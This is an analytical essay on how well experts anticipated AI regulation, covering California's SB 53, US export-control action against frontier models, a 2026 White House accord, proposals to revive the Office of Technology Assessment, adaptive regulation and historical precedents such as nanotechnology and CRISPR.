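In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He then sought advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, without endorsing any particular bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

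| Experts' advice, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Make developers more open about safety | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
| Set up a system for reporting incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted for staff who work on serious risks |
| Encourage assessment by outsiders | Not required, but large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
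| Do not rely on computing power alone to decide who is covered | Covers models above 10^26 operations, with the strictest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |

Nearly everything in the report carried over into the law except a firm role for outside assessors. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier vetoed bill, expanded SB 53 in July to take the report's advice. As with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the closest match between a report and a law came where the government had asked for a design. The experts also knew from the earlier veto what the governor would not sign.

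### Export controls and the 2026 accord

In the most surprising federal action, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

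Several people had recognized that export law could apply to AI models. In November 2018 the Commerce Department listed AI among the emerging technologies it might control. In May 2024 members of the House introduced the ENFORCE Act, a bill to give the department clearer power over exports of AI systems. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department published a rule requiring licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

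These officials and legislators were right about the instrument, but they wanted to use it to keep advanced AI from foreign rivals, above all China. None of the three measures was meant to make an American company withdraw its own product. Anderljung and colleagues came closer on the purpose, because they described a government that could block the deployment of a dangerous model, but they expected a regulator with powers designed for the job. To predict what happened, a forecaster would have had to combine the officials' and legislators' instrument with the purpose Anderljung and colleagues described.

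When Congress does not pass a law on a new technology, American agencies tend to stretch existing laws to cover it, as they did for engineered microbes in 1986 and for crash reports on automated cars in 2021. The 2016 report correctly predicted that most AI regulation would rely on existing law, but it focused on the ordinary regulators of cars, aircraft and medicines.

On 29 September 2026 leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal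 controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord's form resembles that of the July 2023 promises, so a return to voluntary commitments was not hard to foresee, though the deadlines and auditors are newer.

### Schiff's forecasts

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, makes a broader set of predictions. The chapter appeared in a 2026 handbook, but Schiff released a version in 2025, and the text mentions the repeal of the Biden order and the June 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute. Because those events had already happened, only predictions about later events count toward Schiff's score.

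Schiff compares AI with aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software. Schiff considers climate policy, where countries agree on broad goals and then do as they choose, the closest parallel for international AI rules. National governments would keep control, with the EU and China favouring central rules and the United States leaving more to separate agencies and industry. Companies and experts would dominate, the public would have little say, and regulators would concentrate on problems they can test for, such as bias, privacy and safety.

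Most of this has proved accurate, partly because it extends trends that were already visible. The 2026 accord is a voluntary national arrangement on safety between a government and a few companies. Schiff also wrote that much would depend on whether auditing and certification worked, and outside auditors are now central to the accord. The chapter is weakest where it describes American policy as decentralised. Schiff noticed some interest in federal consolidation, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models was a more forceful use of central power than the chapter suggests. The chapter's list of "wildcards" includes sudden technical progress, a disaster and changes in relations between the great powers, but it omits the possibility that a government would use an old law in a new way.

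Schiff made a testable prediction that major regulations would become harder to update once the AI Act was in force. The original Act took over three years from proposal to entry into force, while the 2026 amendment took about eight months. Schiff was wrong, at least for changes that industry wanted or that followed a public scandal. Adding costly new duties may still prove hard.

Schiff also writes that policymakers were "largely blindsided" by generative AI. This is a little too harsh on European legislators, who had been drafting provisions on general-purpose systems for a year before ChatGPT. But they underestimated the subject's importance, and their first draft would have left most such systems out.

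### Scores and open verdicts

| Who expected or proposed what | Issue | Instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2019: risk-based rules for trustworthy AI | Right, but assigned | Largely right, and the Commission built on its work | No date; law in 2024, most high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Commission, 2021: no separate rules for general-purpose models | **Omission** | Added during negotiation | None |
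| White House report, 2016: adapt existing rules | Right about reporting, wrong to set long-term risks aside | Partly right; old powers, but unexpected ones | No date |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023: reporting and perhaps licences for frontier models | Right, but already under discussion | Right on reporting; licences arrived only in effect | No date; reporting came within four months |
| California experts, 2025: openness, incident reports, whistleblowers | Right, but assigned | Mostly right, and the bill's author followed them | No date; 15 weeks |
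| Policy Delphi, 2024: enforcement will matter most | Right so far | Partly right; the change needed new legislation | No date |
| Commerce Department and House sponsors, 2018–25: export controls on AI | Foreign access, not withdrawal by an American company | Right | No date |
| Schiff, 2025–26: national, company-led and mostly technical governance | Mostly right so far | Right on voluntary measures, wrong on how hard laws would be to amend | No date |

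Several of these scores could change. It is too early to tell whether the Act's high-risk rules work, because most companies do not have to follow them before December 2027, and legislators, who have already moved the date once, may do so again. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The Delphi participants' doubts about global institutions could still prove wrong by 2030. It is also unclear whether the withdrawal of June 2026 was an isolated episode or the start of regular licensing. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The accord's first test will be on 31 December, when the six companies are due to have their auditors in place.

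## Proposals for using expert anticipation in AI governance

Experts have correctly identified problems more often than they have predicted which laws would follow or when. Based on this record, some reformers want to fund more expert assessment of AI, while others want AI laws that depend less on forecasts.

### A new assessment office for Congress

Four Democrats and one Republican are the lead sponsors of the bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Mark Takano wants the office to give members feedback on legislation as well as explain new technologies. Sean Casten asked how many revolutionary technologies Congress had failed to fund in favour of "less useful dead ends". Predicting which technologies will succeed is much harder than reviewing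 a bill, and there is little evidence that OTA could have done it.

Advocates point out that Congress writes its own laws. In parliamentary systems, civil servants develop more of the policy, as Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, notes in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) warns that members without their own experts may have to learn about AI from the companies selling it. An office would also be cheap. The Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that in May 2025, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million, less than a third of what OTA received in fiscal 1995, before adjusting for inflation.

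OTA's assessment of the polygraph, or "lie detector", is a good example of what such an office can do. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that OTA found only limited scientific evidence for polygraph testing in 1983, when American employers outside the federal government were giving job applicants more than a million tests a year. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the tests. Unions had long campaigned against them and many states already restricted them, so OTA was not the only influence.

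A new office might still fail if few legislators use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) attributes OTA's closure to how few members of Congress used it. OTA took most of a decade to earn trust, and by 1984 it was independent enough to refuse when the Pentagon asked it to withdraw a paper on missile defence, but it never became useful to most members. The Federation proposes building demand from the start. This is sensible, but it could weaken early warning, because busy legislators mostly ask about bills already in front of them.

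The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a rival plan, a draft bill that would write the Government Accountability Office's existing science and technology office into law instead of starting a new one. Legal status would not guarantee the office's budget, since Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the law that created it.

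### Real-time assessment and the nanotechnology test

In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) argued that governments can make good decisions without accurate forecasts. Nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage. They wanted social scientists to work alongside engineers from the start of a research programme, instead of writing a report for a legislature once the technology existed.

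Their example was nanotechnology, the design of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The American government was spending more than $400 million on it in fiscal 2001 and promising sweeping benefits. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned that it could lead to disastrous self-replicating machines. Guston and Sarewitz thought that nobody had to decide in advance who was right. Their method has four parts, which run at the same time:

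- Study how people responded to similar technologies in the past.
- Map which laboratories are working on what.
- Track public knowledge and attitudes through surveys and media coverage.
- Bring researchers and lay people together to discuss possible effects.

One case was a tiny crystal with pores shaped to trap air pollution. Engineers might release large numbers of these crystals into dirty air, and people might reasonably worry about breathing them in. If researchers heard this concern early, they could change the design before a company had invested in it.

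Guston and Sarewitz also proposed a way to test the method. The team writes a first scenario of the technology's effects, and the discussions produce alternatives. If one of the alternatives comes about instead of the original, the team records that as an outcome of the project. This test is weak because first scenarios are usually wrong, even without the discussions. The team would need to compare the results with those of a similar laboratory that didn't hold them.

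Nanotechnology became a trial of these ideas. A 2003 American law called for public discussion of the research, and in 2005 the National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University with Guston as director. Social scientists who worked inside laboratories reported that engineers sometimes changed their materials or safety practices as a result. The disaster Joy warned about did not happen, and neither did a revolt like the one over engineered crops. Regulators mostly adapted existing law. The European Union, for example, has required cosmetics labels to identify nanomaterials since 2013. However, there may have been little to fight about, because nanotechnology spread into many ordinary products, where shoppers hardly noticed it.

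Anticipatory governance extends this approach from the laboratory to government. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) divides it into five parts: learning from similar technologies, understanding the assumptions of those who govern, seeing how a technology interacts with others, noticing weak early signals, and engaging the public. The paper proposes a global observatory for AI in the nuclear industry, where much AI use is undocumented. Verma and Williams acknowledge that earlier projects on self-driving cars and solar geoengineering built only the public engagement part, and only as single events. The full version has therefore had little testing.

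Preparing for several futures is hard to prove wrong, which is also a weakness of long lists of policy options. Its supporters can answer by pointing to concrete preparations that others can check, such as trained inspectors, test methods and legal powers. For example, anyone could have checked that American gene therapy reviewers had their procedures ready before the first authorised trial.

### Nordmann's objection

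The philosopher Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, thinks that imagining the future can stop people from seeing the present. Nordmann's example is fracking, which extracts oil and gas by cracking rock with pressurised fluid. The idea was old, but its spread surprised policy makers and assessors because they expected the newest science to determine how people would get their energy. Nordmann would rather have officials train, as firefighters and pilots do, for accidents that can happen in the world they already know. Nordmann also thinks that judging future people's technologies for them is a kind of paternalism, because their values will differ from ours.

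Guston replied that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann answered that people can still imagine better societies and argue about them, as long as they treat these visions as proposals rather than forecasts.

European AI law gives Nordmann's objection some support, since legislators knew about nudification apps for years before they banned them. The objection is less persuasive for unprecedented dangers, because firefighters already know what a fire is like, while no one has experienced these dangers. It does not apply to testing current models for dangerous abilities, since the models already exist.

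### Rules that are easy to correct

In response to his dilemma, Collingridge proposed that governments make decisions they can easily reverse. *The Social Control of Technology* advises decision makers to prefer options whose failures show up quickly and cost little to fix, and to keep looking for errors after they have chosen.

Adaptive regulation applies this idea to law: legislators include a review, an expiry date or a trigger so that a rule can change as evidence arrives. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) argues that AI needs such rules because expert knowledge about it can go out of date within months, while legislators often leave a law unchanged for five or ten years. It calls for binding minimum standards that regulators can keep improving. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) has more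 confidence in "soft law", meaning informal and experimental arrangements that need no statute. Reuel and Undheim accept soft law for trying out rules, but not as a substitute for them.

The American email law of 1986 is good evidence for building reviews into laws. Its 180-day rule had no expiry date, so it stayed in force long after cheap storage had made it outdated. By contrast, every three years officials reconsider the exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks.

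The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's computing threshold as technology improves, so Europe has already adopted part of what Reuel and Undheim recommend. They wrongly criticise the Act for fixing the threshold with no way to revise it.

Reuel and Undheim list regulatory uncertainty and capture by industry among the drawbacks of frequent revision. Companies find it harder to plan, and each review gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule. Fixed review dates and published criteria reduce the uncertainty. Industry capture also affects permanent laws, since the delay to the AI Act's main duties came through an ordinary amendment.

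A more serious difficulty is that reversing a rule may not undo what happened under it. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Following Collingridge's advice would therefore mean releasing powerful models in stages as well as writing flexible laws about them.

### Scanning ahead and auditing afterwards

Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who studies the biosciences, thinks governments concentrate on whether to approve a technology and neglect what comes before and after. He proposes an international scanning group with at least ten full-time specialists, who would publish a yearly report on perhaps five technologies that deserve attention. Separate audit groups would follow technologies already in use, possibly including AI, and report regularly on how people use them, what benefits and harms have appeared, and what governments should do. He estimates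 that the scanning would cost $5 million to $10 million a year and the audits about five times as much.

The main evidence comes from CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes. In January 2015, Greely and 13 other academics met in Napa, California. They advised against editing human embryos to start a pregnancy unless it proved safe and society approved. National science academies took up the subject, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Greely still considers the effort a partial success, because years of discussion had prepared scientists to condemn the experiment almost unanimously. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, calls the same births a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. Both judgments are right, because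 the Napa group identified the danger but had no power to enforce its advice.

Scanning worked better at iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. According to *iGEM and Gene Drives*, its safety advisers met in September 2015 and discussed gene drives, which spread a gene unusually fast through a wild population. When a Minnesota team proposed a gene drive project in 2016, iGEM could write a policy quickly. It also set its own competition rules, so it could act on the warning itself.

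Audits would come after a technology is in wide use, when companies and customers will resist changes to it and the politicians who approved it have little to gain from learning that it went badly. Greely accepts this but thinks independent facts would still help investors, insurers and governments. Audits would also routinely check what the experts had predicted, and such checks are scarce in every case since the 1970s.

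### Regulating effects

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that governments should regulate a technology's effects on people rather than the technology itself. He writes that governments regulated railways' rates and worker safety, not their tracks and switches. For AI, he would start with effects such as monopoly power and lost jobs. This approach doesn't require forecasting how AI will develop, and it suits the American habit of extending existing laws.

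The history is more mixed than Wheeler suggests. In 1893 Congress ordered railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers because so many workers were being hurt. It regulated the equipment to control the effect. A government worried about AI-assisted fraud might likewise have to regulate the models.

The risk is that regulators will wait too long, as they did with asbestos. Wheeler acknowledges that AI leaves regulators less time than older inventions did; the spindle, a basic part of early textile machines, took almost 120 years by his account to spread beyond Europe. He also assumed that research towards human-like AI was moving slowly, which is no longer true.

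Wheeler's principle is easier to defend if an effect can be demonstrated in a test as well as in an accident. Regulators could then act when laboratory tests show that a model can do something dangerous. They would still need experts to decide which abilities to test, so this version requires some of the forecasting Wheeler hoped to avoid.

### Choosing a precedent

Another way to anticipate AI regulation is to ask which earlier technology AI most resembles. Vermeer examined four candidates.

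| Comparison | What it assumes about AI | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Developers need scarce physical materials, and rival countries agree on the danger | The finished product is a file that people can copy, and experts disagree about the danger |
| The internet | The risks are small enough for engineers and companies to set the rules | People have worried about AI's dangers from the start, and rivals may not share the engineers' norms |
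| Encryption | Software spreads despite government controls | The possible harms are probably larger, and the most powerful models still need large numbers of specialised chips |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers agree on the risks and will pause if asked | They do not agree, and companies ignored a public call for a pause in 2023 |

Vermeer's preferred model for governing AI depends on how the technology turns out. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, an international agency like the one for nuclear energy might work. If the risks are minimal, the internet is a better model. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer prefers the shared norms of genetic engineering and treats encryption as a warning against aggressive controls. Using this advice therefore requires first predicting how costly and dangerous AI will be, which the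 comparison was supposed to help with.

The four cases are not a fair sample of technologies either, since Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. In the nuclear case, President Kennedy predicted in the 1960s that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. But fears like Kennedy's helped to produce the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, so his warning may have helped to limit that spread.

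People can also draw opposite lessons from one precedent. An AI company that cites the 1975 Asilomar conference in favour of self-regulation leaves out the local regulation that followed. Vermeer presents the conference as a widely admired example of scientists managing uncertain risks, but the essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that self-policing was only a small part of the story. In autumn 1976, a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, met twice a week to question Harvard and MIT scientists, and a complete ban was possible if the board could not agree on rules. The city adopted stricter requirements than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections, and still became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

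### Does the record apply to AI?

AI differs from the earlier cases in at least three ways: it is developing faster, some of its possible harms may be irreversible, and a few companies hold most of the important information.

Detailed advice is less useful for AI because the technology changes quickly. The main American drone rule came seven years after the committee's report, and AI goes through many generations of models in that time. But the obstacles that delay laws are mostly political. Disputes over state powers, which helped to stop the recombinant DNA and automated car bills, are just as likely to stop a bill on AI. People who predicted federal statutes have a poor record, and those who predict one on AI will probably do no better. Rapid change also helps forecasters, who can find out in two years instead of twenty whether they were right.

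Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting on uncertain warnings. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a permanent loss of $50 billion if the warning behind it is correct. A government that acted on 20 warnings, only one of them correct, would spend $20 billion to avoid the $50 billion loss, so a precision of 5% would be good enough. If it acted on 60 warnings and only one was correct, it would spend $10 billion more than it saved. Governments can therefore tolerate lower precision in warnings about AI than in warnings about most earlier technologies, but only within limits.

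Precautions can be hard to reverse too. After the Second World War, the United States classified categories of nuclear research and gave the government a monopoly on the key materials. According to Issues in Science and Technology, officials used this secrecy to silence critics, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs. A licensing system for AI could also remain in place after the danger that justified it has passed.

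Because knowledge about AI is concentrated in the companies developing it, insiders know more than outsiders about what it will soon be able to do, but they are also harder to trust because outsiders can't study an unreleased model unless the company lets them. In the 1970s, biologists could check for themselves whether laboratory bacteria carrying recombinant DNA were dangerous. The Berlin assessment of engineered crops had a milder version of the AI problem, because companies did not tell the other participants about their plans. Independent experts will probably predict AI less well than they predicted earlier technologies unless the law gives them access. Disclosure rules may therefore improve predictions more than another expert panel would.

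### A worked example

Suppose a legislature has to decide whether hospitals may let AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, change patients' prescriptions without a doctor's approval. An expert panel estimates a 20% chance that serious errors will exceed five per million changes in some six-month period before 2030. All the figures here are invented. The law could say:

- **Starting rule.** From 1 January 2028 hospitals may use the agents, but must report the number of changes and every serious error to the health regulator.
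- **Trigger.** If confirmed serious errors exceed five per million changes in any six months, a doctor must approve every change, starting 30 days later.
- **Review date.** On 1 January 2030 the national audit office publishes a review of the rule and of the panel's forecast.
- **Default.** If the legislature does nothing after the review, the requirements then in force continue.

In the first half of 2029, agents make 2 million changes and hospitals confirm 14 serious errors, or seven per million, so doctors must start approving changes. The panel had given this a 20% chance, so its Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, which is poor. But if the panel's probabilities are accurate, events it gives a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the auditors would have to score many of its forecasts together before calling it unreliable.

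The audit office would do the checking because the panel and the regulator both have reasons to defend their earlier judgements. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office could fill this role. Its staff would inspect a random sample of patient records, since hospitals might under-report errors to avoid the stricter rule. They would also record how many hospitals had voluntarily asked doctors to approve changes. If most had done so, a low error rate would not prove that the panel had been too worried.

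This kind of trigger suits a harm that hospitals can detect and stop after a few cases. It would be a bad choice for a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, because the first incident could be a catastrophe. The trigger for such a model would have to be a test result that outside evaluators can measure before release, and the default would have to be no release until the evaluators finish.
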